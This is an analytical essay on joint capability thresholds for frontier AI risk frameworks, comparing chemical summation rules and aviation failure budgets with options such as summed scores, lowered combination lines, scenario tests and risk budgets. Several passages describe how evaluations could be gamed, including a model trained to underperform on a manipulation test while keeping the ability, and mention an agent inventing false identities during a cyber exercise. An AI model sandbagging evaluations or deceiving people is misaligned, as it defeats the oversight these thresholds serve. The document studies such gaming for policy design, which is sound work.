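A company could store moderate amounts of many dangerous substances and stay below the threshold for each one. To cover such cases, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) includes a summation rule. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides the amount of each by the relevant threshold and adds up the fractions. The operator does this separately for health hazards, physical hazards (such as explosives and flammable liquids) and hazards to the aquatic environment.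 The directive covers the site if any of the three totals is 1 or more.

Suppose a site holds 2 tonnes of the most acutely toxic substances, 20 tonnes of a less toxic group and 6 tonnes of explosives. The European Union's lower-tier thresholds for these are 5, 50 and 10 tonnes.

| Hazard | Amount held | Lower-tier quantity | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: most acutely toxic | 2 t | 5 t | 0.4 |
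| Health: less acutely toxic | 20 t | 50 t | 0.4 |
| Physical: explosives | 6 t | 10 t | 0.6 |

The health total is 0.8 and the physical total is 0.6, so the site is not covered, even though all three fractions add up to 1.4. If the company also stored 15 tonnes of substances that damage particular organs after a single exposure, which have a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, the health total would rise to 1.1 and the lower-tier requirements would apply. The site would still be far below the upper tier, where the thresholds are 20, 200 and 200 tonnes and the health total would be only 0.275.

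The rule probably uses three groups because the substances in each can contribute to the same kind of accident, though the notes that set it out do not give a reason. Two toxic substances can poison the same people in one release, so it makes sense to add them together. A poison and a river pollutant mostly harm different things in different ways, and a single total would bring in sites where no plausible accident involved everything in the sum. Because the groups are based on kinds of harm rather than chemical mechanisms, they are broader than the ones a toxicologist would use for dose addition. Some substances belong to more than one group. The operator counts a substance that is both toxic and flammable in both the health and physical totals, using the lowest quantity that applies in each group.

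Dangers can still combine across groups. An explosion can break open a tank of poison, so explosives and toxic substances on one site may be more dangerous together than apart. But the summation rule adds up dangers only within each group, and the highest of the three totals determines whether a site is covered, much as the worst category determines the result in the AI frameworks. A site with totals of 0.9 each for health, physical hazards and the environment is therefore outside the rules.

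The EU did consider that a small hazard can set off a large one. An operator may ignore a substance present at no more than 2 per cent of its threshold quantity, but only if it is stored where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. A few kilograms of explosive would therefore count if they were beside a chlorine tank but not if they were in a distant shed. Even when they count, the operator adds them only to the total for physical hazards.

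### Dividing an accident rate among a hundred failures

Aircraft regulators instead started with a total risk they considered tolerable and divided it into a limit for each possible failure. This gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight.

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, British officials in the 1960s took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10 per cent of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident no more than once in 10 million hours. To use that total, however, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every dangerous failure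 in the aircraft and add up the probabilities, which the officials found onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000, and 1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the former European aviation authorities, gives the same derivation and says that the figure of 100 possible catastrophic failures was "assumed, arbitrarily" rather than counted. If an aircraft had 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, its systems could cause a severe accident three times as often as intended. The FAA also accepts some imprecision, and may treat a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as close enough to the limit. But manufacturers will probably bring many failures well below the limit,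 which leaves room for those close to it.

Adding the probabilities requires very little scientific knowledge. The probability that at least one of a hundred events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are connected. If a regulator divides the total allowed probability among the possible failures and enforces each share, the total therefore stays within its limit, provided that the list of failures is complete. A toxicologist who assumes dose addition has to know something about how the chemicals work, while an aviation regulator only has to know that every failure on the list leads to a crash.

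Calculating the probability of each item is difficult because a single catastrophic failure condition may itself be a combination of failures. The FAA warns that several minor or major failures can add up to a catastrophic one, and recommends assessing such combinations where systems are closely connected. Suppose that two systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. If a single fault, such as a loss of power, always disables both systems together, the probability is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the limit. The regulators therefore ask manufacturers to look for common causes. They also don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

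The FAA does not treat the figures as very precise. It describes them as guidelines for engineering judgement and says they do not represent its goals for accident rates. It keeps these numbers from the 1960s because aircraft designed with them, together with the rule against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service.

### What AI testing has and lacks

To use any of these rules, a regulator must express the separate dangers in a common unit, know how they combine, and have a limit for the total.

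Uplift is the closest thing AI testing has to a common unit, because it is a multiple in every domain. But companies measure it against different baselines, and many of their tests produce only scores. A developer could divide each score by its threshold, as an employer divides a concentration by its limit, but the resulting fractions might not be comparable. A model at 90 per cent of a hacking threshold does not necessarily create 90 per cent of the risk at that threshold, and a threshold in one domain may represent far more harm than a threshold in another. Workplace limits have this weakness too, but toxicologists can at least measure how the response changes with the dose. AI developers have no comparable curve relating test scores to harm.

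Knowledge of how the dangers combine is even patchier. The arithmetic of chains and alternative routes is clear. Aviation engineers use it when they multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together and add those of failures that are each enough on their own, and they can take many of the numbers from the components' service records. Silva and colleagues could choose between two theories by mixing the chemicals and observing the result. The cyber, biology and persuasion experiments on AI each stayed within one domain, so they don't allow such a comparison.

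Developers also mostly lack a total risk limit to divide among domains. OpenAI defines severe harm by a number of deaths or a sum of money but gives no probability, and Google accepts a level of risk without putting a number on it. The risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues propose would supply such a total. A developer could use the sum of fractions without estimating any probabilities, because its total is always 1, meaning one full limit's worth of exposure, but the existing thresholds would have to be trustworthy as limits.

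Regulators in the other fields set limits before they had all three. The British officials guessed the number of catastrophic failures, and the EU's scientific committees recommend dose addition for chemicals whose mechanism nobody knows. Such guesses are easier to defend when experience can correct them. Airlines fly enough hours for regulators to notice if an aircraft is much less safe than they assumed. AI developers, however, are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not yet happened, so they would learn little from a period without one about whether they had set a joint limit in the right place.

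## What forms could a joint criterion for AI take?

A developer could write a joint criterion in at least five ways: add up a model's scores, lower the thresholds for models that are fairly strong in several domains, test whole attacks that cross domains, divide up a total risk limit, or treat high general ability as a reason to look more closely. These criteria would flag different models for attention. Three invented models, unrelated to models A, B and C in the opening section, illustrate this. Each score is the fraction of the domain's capability threshold that the model has reached.

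| Model | Cyber | Manipulation | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Model A is moderately capable in every domain, B is a cyber specialist, and C is strong at both cyber and manipulation. No score reaches the threshold of 1, so the developer clears all three under the per-domain rule. A joint criterion would supplement that rule, so the developer would still flag any model that reached a single threshold.

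### Adding up the fractions

The developer could copy the workplace rule for mixed air contaminants, add up the three fractions, and flag any model whose total reaches 1. The totals are 1.8 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.7 for C, so the developer would flag all three.

Flagging B is hard to justify. Most of its total comes from cyber, where it is below the threshold, and the other 0.2 comes from scores so low that any modern chatbot might have them. If every current model scores at least 0.1 in each domain, the sum in effect lowers a specialist's threshold from 1 to 0.8, although the specialist has no other significant capability to combine with its main one. The developer could fix this by ignoring fractions below 0.2, much as the EU lets operators of dangerous sites ignore very small quantities. B's total would then be 0.9, C's 1.6 and A's still 1.8.

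A more general fix is to give large fractions more weight than small ones. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the fractions in n domains, choose a number p, and calculate

score = (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p).

The developer flags the model if the score is 1 or more. With p = 1, the score is the sum of the fractions. With p = 2, C's score is the square root of 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.01, which is 1.14. As p grows, the smaller fractions contribute less and the score approaches the largest fraction, which gives the per-domain rule.

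| p | A | B | C | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.70 | A, B and C |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.14 | A and C |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.01 | C |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 | None |
| Very large (per-domain rule) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | None |

The ranking of the models reverses completely between the top row and the bottom one, and A looks the most dangerous under the plain sum and the least dangerous under the per-domain rule. The developer flags B only if p is below about 1.2, A only if it is below about 2.15, and C only if it is below about 3.1. A developer who picked p by checking which models it flagged would be fitting the rule to a verdict they had already reached, even though many people would probably find the result for p = 2 the most sensible of the five.

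The number p describes how quickly danger rises as an ability approaches its threshold, which a developer could in principle investigate. With p = 2, a model halfway to a threshold uses a quarter of the limit, and with p = 3 it uses an eighth. If the harm in each domain grew with the square of the score, and harms in different domains added together, p = 2 would be exactly right. If abilities multiply each other's effect, as in the three-step operation, even the plain sum (p = 1) may be too lenient, and a developer might want p below 1. With p = 0.5, a model a quarter of the way to the threshold in each of two domains already reaches the limit. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI.

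The formula also needs scores that are comparable and accurate. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on three stages of chemical and biological misuse: how much hazardous knowledge a model has, how well its refusals hold up against repeated attempts to get around them, and how usable its answers are once it complies. They report the results as a profile rather than one number, because the stages have different units and a sum would be meaningless. They say their protocol can be used in other domains but its numerical scale cannot. Dividing each score by its own threshold removes the units but, as with workplace limits, does not make the fractions comparable.

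Accuracy matters more for a sum than for the per-domain rule, because errors in the same direction add up. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to grade the harmfulness of answers, and its grades averaged 18.4 points out of 100 higher than those of three human experts. They therefore use the grader only to rank models. If a developer set a threshold of 80 points on such a scale, a model that the experts would score at 40 would get about 58 from the AI grader, which would raise its fraction of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73. The same error in all three domains would raise the total from 1.5 to 2.2, while every score would still be below its threshold.

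The easiest way to game a sum is to change the list of domains. If C's developer stopped rating manipulation, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025, C's total would fall from 1.7 to 0.9 and the developer could clear C, although the model had not changed. A developer could also merge two domains, so that two scores of 0.6 counted as a single 0.6. Splitting domains raises the total instead. If a regulator divided cyber into two domains and B scored 0.9 in each, B's total would rise to 2. Any rule that adds up scores therefore needs a list of domains that the developer can't change at will.

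### Lowering the thresholds for combinations

A developer can set extra, lower thresholds that apply only when a model reaches several of them, instead of adding scores. For example, it might flag any model that scores at least 0.7 in two domains, or at least 0.5 in three. The two-domain rule flags only C, the three-domain rule flags only A, and neither flags B, because it has only one high score.

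Together, these lines give the same verdicts as the formula with p = 2 because the lower lines approximate its curve with straight edges. With p = 2, two equal fractions reach the limit at 0.71 and three reach it at 0.58. The lower lines are somewhat stricter than the curve for models that are moderately good at everything.

This rule needs less information than a sum. The developer only has to know whether each score has passed certain lines on its own scale, so it doesn't matter that the scales have different units. Some of these lines already exist. Google, for example, could create a two-domain rule by deciding what to do when a model reaches two of its alert thresholds at once. The developer can also set different lines for different pairs. If it thought cyber ability and manipulation combine especially well, it could set the line for that pair at 0.6 and leave the line for manipulation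 and CBRN at 0.9.

The straight edges produce odd results. A model with scores of 0.99, 0.69 and 0.49 passes, even though its total of 2.17 is higher than that of A or C. Chance is also most likely to change the result when a score is near a line, and a rule with several lines per domain puts more models near one. For single thresholds, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends more tests, with a larger sample, whenever the margin of error includes the threshold. The same would work here, though it would take some extra time.

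They also suggest keeping a margin of safety in every domain, for example by setting the threshold halfway to human expert level, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. If the existing thresholds were at expert level, this would mean a line at 0.5 in each domain, and the developer would flag A, B and C alike. A uniform margin protects against combinations, but it restricts specialists as much as generalists. Raman and colleagues list interactions between capabilities among the things developers should evaluate, but they mostly discuss several models working together and propose no levels at which two abilities would jointly become intolerable. Their advice on small uplifts is closer to a joint criterion. They think a small gain in one capability should prompt the developer to look for risk more broadly or in more depth.

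A developer who knows the lines can aim just below them. This is a problem if the developer trains C to do badly on the manipulation test but leaves the ability intact, or keeps testing until chance produces a score of 0.69. If the developer instead removes dangerous material from the training data and C's ability to manipulate people really falls to 0.69, the rule has worked, to the extent that the line can be trusted.

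### Testing a whole scenario

In a scenario test, the developer describes an attack that needs abilities from several domains, builds a safe simulation of it, and flags a model that completes the attack or substantially helps a person complete it. The test measures how abilities combine, including any dependence between the steps, while every other form relies on assumptions about this.

The verdicts on A, B and C therefore depend on the test, and the fractions can only suggest its result. Suppose that each threshold is an uplift of 3, that uplift rises linearly from 1 (no help) at a score of 0 to 3 at a score of 1, and that the developer counts a fivefold gain as substantial help. Scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are then uplifts of 1.2, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8. If the steps are independent, the uplifts multiply.

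| Steps in the scenario | A | B | C | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, manipulation and CBRN | 10.6 | 4.0 | 8.1 | A and C |
| Cyber and manipulation | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 | C |
| Cyber and CBRN | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | None |

All three tests are legitimate joint criteria, but the developer would reach a different conclusion about the same models with each one. A scenario test shows whether a model helps with the attack being tested, but the developer still has to decide whether this is the right attack, what counts as substantial help, and who the attacker is. The developer also needs reason to believe that the chosen scenarios are at least as easy for the model as the ones left out.

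To extend its list, Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios, and designs new assessments if it finds any. One of its conditions is that somebody must be able to define a scenario that testers can simulate. This is sensible for a company that wants to measure risks, but it works against including attacks that cross domains. These are harder to simulate because they need a realistic network, realistic people to deceive and realistic technical work in one exercise, so a danger could fail the condition only because it is hard to test.

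According to the Frontier Model Forum, a simulation has to be realistic enough to represent the threat, while including safeguards that prevent the test itself from doing harm. The Forum also describes a less resource-intensive alternative, the bottleneck assessment, in which testers examine only the capabilities that experts consider most relevant. This suits B, whose contribution lies in one domain, better than A, which helps a little with every step and has no single ability that testers would pick out.

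Scenario tests also need many attempts. If a model completes an attack 10 per cent of the time, it has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row and looking harmless. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Tests with human volunteers are even more expensive, as the trial with novices in a biology laboratory showed.

A developer who wanted to pass could choose a scenario with one step beyond any current model, such as a long physical task. The model would fail, and the result would be accurate but uninformative. The developer could also give the model too little time or too few tools, or define substantial help so strictly that only a complete attack counts. An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the scenarios. It would also need to keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to fail.

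### Sharing out a risk budget

The developer could start from the total risk it is willing to accept and divide it among the domains, as the aviation authorities divided a tolerable accident rate among possible failures. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the total as a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A developer that wants to improve its model's coding might give a larger share to cyber risk and leave less for the other domains. It would then use a risk model to turn each share into a capability threshold and a matching level of safeguards. Any two of accepted risk, capability and safeguards determine the third, so a developer that used up its budget could strengthen its safeguards instead of holding back the model.

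How the developer divides the total limit among the domains depends on how they combine. Suppose the developer wants to keep total uplift at or below 3 for an attack that needs all three domains. The uplifts multiply, so each domain's line has to fall to the cube root of 3, about 1.44. Each line would be about 1.73 if the attack needed only two domains, and about 1.32 if it needed four. On the scale used for the scenario test, an uplift of 1.44 corresponds to a score of 0.22. A, B and C each exceed this in at least one domain, so the developer would flag all three.

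In this case the verdicts are right by the developer's own standard, because the predicted total uplifts of 10.6, 4.0 and 8.1 are all above 3. But equal shares can also be far too strict. A model with an uplift of 2 in cyber and no effect elsewhere has a total uplift of 2, which is within the limit, yet the developer would flag it for exceeding the 1.44 line. The developer can reduce this problem by dividing the budget unevenly, for example with a line of 2 for cyber and about 1.22 for each of the others, which also multiply to 3. It could also drop the separate lines, multiply the three measured uplifts, and flag the model if the product exceeds 3. That is more precise, but the cyber team could no longer tell from its own result whether the model has passed, and letting each team work alone is a large part of the appeal of separate lines.

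If the dangers are separate routes to harm, the budget is easier to divide, because the shares only have to add up to the total, as they did in aviation. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), a work of general decision theory that is not about AI, adds separately assessed risks in the same way to get a limit on their joint risk, and describes the result as easy but conservative. One reason is that the sum uses the highest plausible value for each risk. If a developer estimates that three risks are each between 0 and 1 per cent, it has to plan for a total of 3 per cent, although all three are unlikely to be at the top of their range at once.

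Adding up separate risks also misses attacks that cross domains, because no single domain's estimate includes them. A developer using an additive budget would have to reserve a share of it for such attacks, and someone would have to be responsible for estimating that share.

The budget needs more data than any other form. Anterola and colleagues tried to produce the necessary numbers, with discouraging results. For cyber, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A cyber budget of 1 per cent of that harm could therefore be from $1 billion to $10 billion. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any quantitative threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm.

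Such uncertain numbers leave room for wishful thinking. A company could treat two domains as separate routes when they are steps in one attack, which would keep each line at 3 instead of lowering it to 1.73. It could also argue that restricted access to its model reduces the risk. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for this, set at 1 for a publicly available service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for published weights. They consider this multiplier the weakest part of their evidence. A company that halved it would halve its estimated risk without changing the model.

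### Using general ability as a trigger

With a *general-capability trigger*, the developer fully reviews any model that is capable enough overall, without trying to work out which combinations of capabilities are dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, with blanks for each company to fill in its own numbers.

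Under this policy, a company may treat its model as safe to develop and release, with respect to catastrophic risk, if three conditions hold. The model must score below a chosen level on each of several general tests, such as question answering, mathematics and programming. It must also score below deliberately low "pre-hazard" lines on cheap tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition stops holding, the company has to begin intensive evaluations. It repeats them at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one evaluated. A committee and an outside organisation then make the final decision on which dangerous capabilities they can rule out.

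The fractions don't show how A, B and C would do on general tests. If a model's general ability were roughly the average of its three scores, the figures would be 0.6 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.57 for C, and a trigger at 0.5 would send A and C to a full review. If the pre-hazard lines were at half of each threshold, the company would review all three, because one high score is enough.

A false alarm does less harm here than under the other forms because it leads to a review, not immediate restrictions, so it is reasonable to set the trigger low. But METR's sample policy lists a separate threshold for each hazard, and the reviewers decide which of them the model might have reached. If they did only that, they would clear A, B and C again. The trigger becomes a joint criterion only if the review also tests combinations of capabilities, for example with a multi-domain scenario.

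Some regulators use training compute in place of test scores. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute is popular because a company can estimate it before building the model and outsiders can sometimes verify it. The report warns against using compute alone, partly because the same amount produces better models every year and partly because it reveals little about how people will use a model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a compute threshold could lead evaluators to spend time on large, harmless models while missing small, dangerous ones.

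Compute thresholds are also easy to evade. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to produce a more capable model without crossing the threshold: training an existing model further on specialised data, using one model to train another, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. Using one model to train another can reduce the compute needed to as little as a tenth. A company that would otherwise need 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU threshold, might then need only half the threshold. Using more computing power to answer questions can reduce training compute even further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times the most efficient amount for answering usually replaces about a hundred times as much training. According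 to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime with a compute threshold attaches any obligation to computing at the time of use.

Test scores are a better trigger than compute, but a system trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one area and still score poorly overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own definition of frontier AI, which is based on general tests. The problem matters less for combinations, because a model that is moderately good at cyber, manipulation and chemistry will probably be moderately good at most things. The trigger therefore suits A and C, but developers still need the per-domain rule for models that are dangerous in only one area.

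### A fixed rule or a panel's judgement

Whichever form a developer chooses, it has to decide whether to apply a fixed rule to the scores or have a group of people use them to make the decision. The argument for a fixed rule is mostly about timing and incentives. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) holds that experts should define and agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, not once it is under way. A company might spend a year and a great deal of money on model C, then learn its scores three weeks before the planned release. Without a rule, somebody would have to argue that two scores of 0.8 are worse than one, against colleagues pointing out that C has passed every test. The Frontier Model Forum also expects decisions to become more ad hoc when companies have not set thresholds in advance.

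Current practice gives some grounds for this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that uses Google's wording for its cyber threshold, and calls the framework's promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level "vague and discretionary". At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process. That officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to them, assign a model's risk level, and either may approve its release. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, because it expects the right tests to change. This flexibility is useful, but it makes it very hard for an outsider to tell whether Meta judged two similar models by the same standard. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Anterola and colleagues also worry that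 if nobody can compare or audit companies' thresholds, competition will put pressure on a careful company to match a less careful one.

The argument for judgement is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good formula. The plain sum and the p = 2 formula, for example, give C the same score as a variant with 0.8 in cyber, 0.8 in CBRN and only 0.1 in manipulation. A panel would ask which attacks combine cyber ability with chemistry, and whether they are more or less plausible than attacks that combine it with deception. It might reasonably flag one of the two models and clear the other. A panel can also respond to evidence that no formula includes, such as an agent that starts inventing false identities during a cyber exercise.

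Published thresholds also go out of date and invite evasion. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's compute threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. Legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that a compute threshold encourages companies to optimise their models to fall under it without necessarily making them less dangerous. The same could happen with a threshold of 0.7.

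These arguments are compatible if a developer adopts a crude joint rule and lets the panel flag models that pass it, but not clear models that fail it, at least without publishing its reasons and getting an outside body to agree. The EU AI Act similarly combines a rule with judgement. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The rule protects against pressure to approve a release, and the panel covers combinations that nobody thought of when writing the rule. This arrangement causes more false alarms, since a model like B may fail the crude rule for a bad reason and the panel can't freely clear it. A developer who limits the panel's discretion should therefore choose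 a rule that rarely flags specialists, such as p = 2 or the lowered lines, rather than the plain sum.

It also matters who sits on the panel. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk. The case for third parties is at least as strong for a panel that judges combinations of capabilities, because its decisions would be harder to check afterwards than whether a score crossed a threshold.

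The table shows the result of applying each form to the three models, using the invented limits and uplift scale from above. The last row assumes that general ability is the average of the three scores.

| Form | A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | B (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | C (0.8, 0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-domain rule | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Sum of fractions, limit 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
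| Formula with p = 2, limit 1 | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| Lowered line: two domains at 0.7 | Cleared | Cleared | Flagged |
| Lowered line: three domains at 0.5 | Flagged | Cleared | Cleared |
| Scenario test: all three domains, fivefold gain | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| Scenario test: cyber and manipulation, fivefold gain | Cleared | Cleared | Flagged |
| Risk budget: uplift of 1.44 in each domain | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
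| General-capability trigger at 0.5 | Full review | No review | Full review |

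## How could the position of a joint line be justified?

The limits in the last comparison, such as a total score of 1 or a score of 0.7 in two domains, came from invented numbers. A developer who adopted one would have to explain why the line belongs there and not slightly higher or lower. The scores can't justify its position, because they rank models without showing how much more dangerous one model is than another.

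### Why scores have no common unit

Cybench, a widely used test of hacking ability, has 40 tasks and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. A developer could report the number of tasks a model solved or the fastest human team's time on the hardest task the model solved. Both measures are reasonable and would usually rank models in the same order.

Models D and E are invented. In this example, a model at the cyber threshold would solve 32 tasks, the hardest of which took the fastest team 10 hours. The last two columns show each model's fraction of the cyber threshold plus its fraction of the manipulation threshold.

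| Model | Hacking tasks solved (threshold 32) | Hardest task solved (threshold 10 hours) | Manipulation score (threshold 20) | Total, counting tasks | Total, using solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 24 | 9 hours | 4 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| E | 12 | 1 hour | 13 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

With a limit of 1, the developer flags E and clears D when counting tasks, but does the reverse when using solving times, even though the models, their answers and the threshold are the same.

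Under the per-domain rule, neither model reaches a threshold on either scale, and any other scale that keeps the models in order would give the same verdict. A joint criterion that adds scores loses this advantage. Lowered thresholds keep it only in part, because "70 per cent of the threshold" means about 22 tasks on one scale and seven hours on the other, and those may describe models of quite different ability.

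Even the order of tasks by difficulty can be doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that solving time is a noisy guide to difficulty, since some tasks are long but not hard, and the fastest team may not be typical. The researchers found no reliable measure of difficulty for BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, so they had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings with a voting method, and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

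### From a tolerable risk to a line

A developer can fix this by converting scores into a quantity that means the same thing in every domain before combining them. Koessler and colleagues do this for one domain at a time when they derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, and a developer can extend their method to several domains. The three-step operation from earlier, with an unaided chance of 0.1 at each step, shows how.

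1. *Choose a tolerable risk.* With a hundred attempts a year and no AI, the operation succeeds about once a decade. Suppose that a regulator decides to tolerate three successes a decade. The limit on total uplift is then 3.
2. *Write the scenario.* The actor needs cyber ability, then persuasion, then science, and every step must succeed.
3. *Estimate the uplift at each step.* Experts or trials establish how much a model with a given test result helps at that step. For this model, the answer is 2 each time.
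4. *Combine the steps.* If they are independent, the total uplift is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or eight successes a decade.
5. *Mark every capability profile that exceeds the limit.* The developer repeats the calculation for other possible results and flags any model whose total is above 3.

Because the steps multiply, the rule becomes a sum when the developer takes logarithms. Write uᵢ for the uplift in domain i and T for the limit. The developer flags the model if

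log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ > log T.

In natural logarithms, an uplift of 2 counts as 0.69 and the limit of 3 as 1.10. The model's total is 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08, which is over the limit, so the developer flags it. A model with an uplift of 2.9 in one domain and no uplift elsewhere totals 1.06, which is under the limit, so the developer clears it.

Dividing both sides by log T gives the sum of fractions that employers use for contaminated air, with the logarithm of uplift in place of a concentration. Each uplift of 2 uses 63 per cent of the limit, and the three together use 189 per cent. The developer does not have to choose p by looking at which models each value flags, because the structure of the attack determines the formula.

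The table shows the fifth step for two domains when the model gives no help with the science. The rows are cyber uplifts and the columns are manipulation uplifts. Every profile in the table is below a per-domain threshold of 3.

| Cyber uplift | Manipulation 1.0 | Manipulation 1.4 | Manipulation 1.8 | Manipulation 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 (flag) |
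| 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 (flag) | 4.7 (flag) |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 (flag) | 4.7 (flag) | 6.8 (flag) |

The developer clears ten of the sixteen profiles. If the model also had a science uplift of 1.4, it would clear only six.

The conversion also settles the case of D and E. Suppose experts put D's uplift at 2.5 in cyber and 1.3 in manipulation, which multiply to 3.25, and E's at 1.2 and 2.2, which multiply to 2.64. The developer flags D and clears E whether it records the cyber result as 24 tasks or as nine hours, because both describe the same performance and lead to the same estimate.

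The sum is right only if the steps are independent. If they aren't, the developer has to add a correction. In the earlier example where a single underlying skill decides one attempt in ten, the total is 2.5 instead of 8, so the correction is −1.16. This lowers the sum from 2.08 to 0.92, which is below the limit. Without evidence about how the steps are connected, a developer can't be sure whether the corrected sum is over the limit, even with perfect measurements in each domain.

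### How much risk is tolerable?

The limit of 3 depends on the number of attempts as well as on the regulator's choice. With 300 groups a year instead of 100, the operation would already succeed three times a decade without AI, the limit on uplift would be 1, and the developer would have to flag a model that helped at all. The same tolerable risk therefore gives a different limit for each scenario, and an uplift of 3 can be trivial for one operation and disastrous for another. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise setting limits on the absolute increase in risk. They note that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

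Koessler and colleagues found three main ways in which regulators choose a tolerable level of risk. Regulators consider the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, copy the level used in another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, but the levels they could copy vary widely. For an accident killing 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Part of this spread comes from differences in what the limits cover, such as a tunnel or the transport of dangerous goods. Even so, a factor of 100,000 is 11.5 on the logarithmic scale, while the whole three-step example came to 2.08. The choice of a tolerable risk can therefore move the line much further than most disagreements about uplift.

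Two further choices matter for combinations. The first is whether larger accidents must be more than proportionally rarer, as under the Dutch nuclear limit, which requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. The second is the period in which the harm must occur. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, which would put it out of scope. Operations that need several kinds of ability probably tend to be slow too, so a short period could exclude the attacks that a joint line is meant to prevent.

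One argument is that regulators should ideally set the limit, since the public bears the harm and companies have weaker incentives to set it where society would want it. Until regulators do, a company that releases a model is accepting some level of risk without stating it.

### What existing risk models estimate

Researchers have begun to build risk models that could supply the uplifts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. An assessor starts with an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, and traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor also works backwards from possible harms, then gathers the estimates into a report card.

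This approach can cover attacks that cross domains. Wisakanto and colleagues write that risks often arise from unexpected interactions between two or more capabilities, and they criticise developers' scaling policies for overlooking such interactions. But they offer only a procedure, and the assessor must supply the estimates. They also recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would require historical data that doesn't exist for AI. Such bands reflect the lack of data, but they are too coarse for a limit of 3. The model raises the three-step operation's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.008, and both figures fall in a band from 0.001 to 0.01. An assessor using such bands could easily miss this eightfold increase, though they would notice a hundredfold one.

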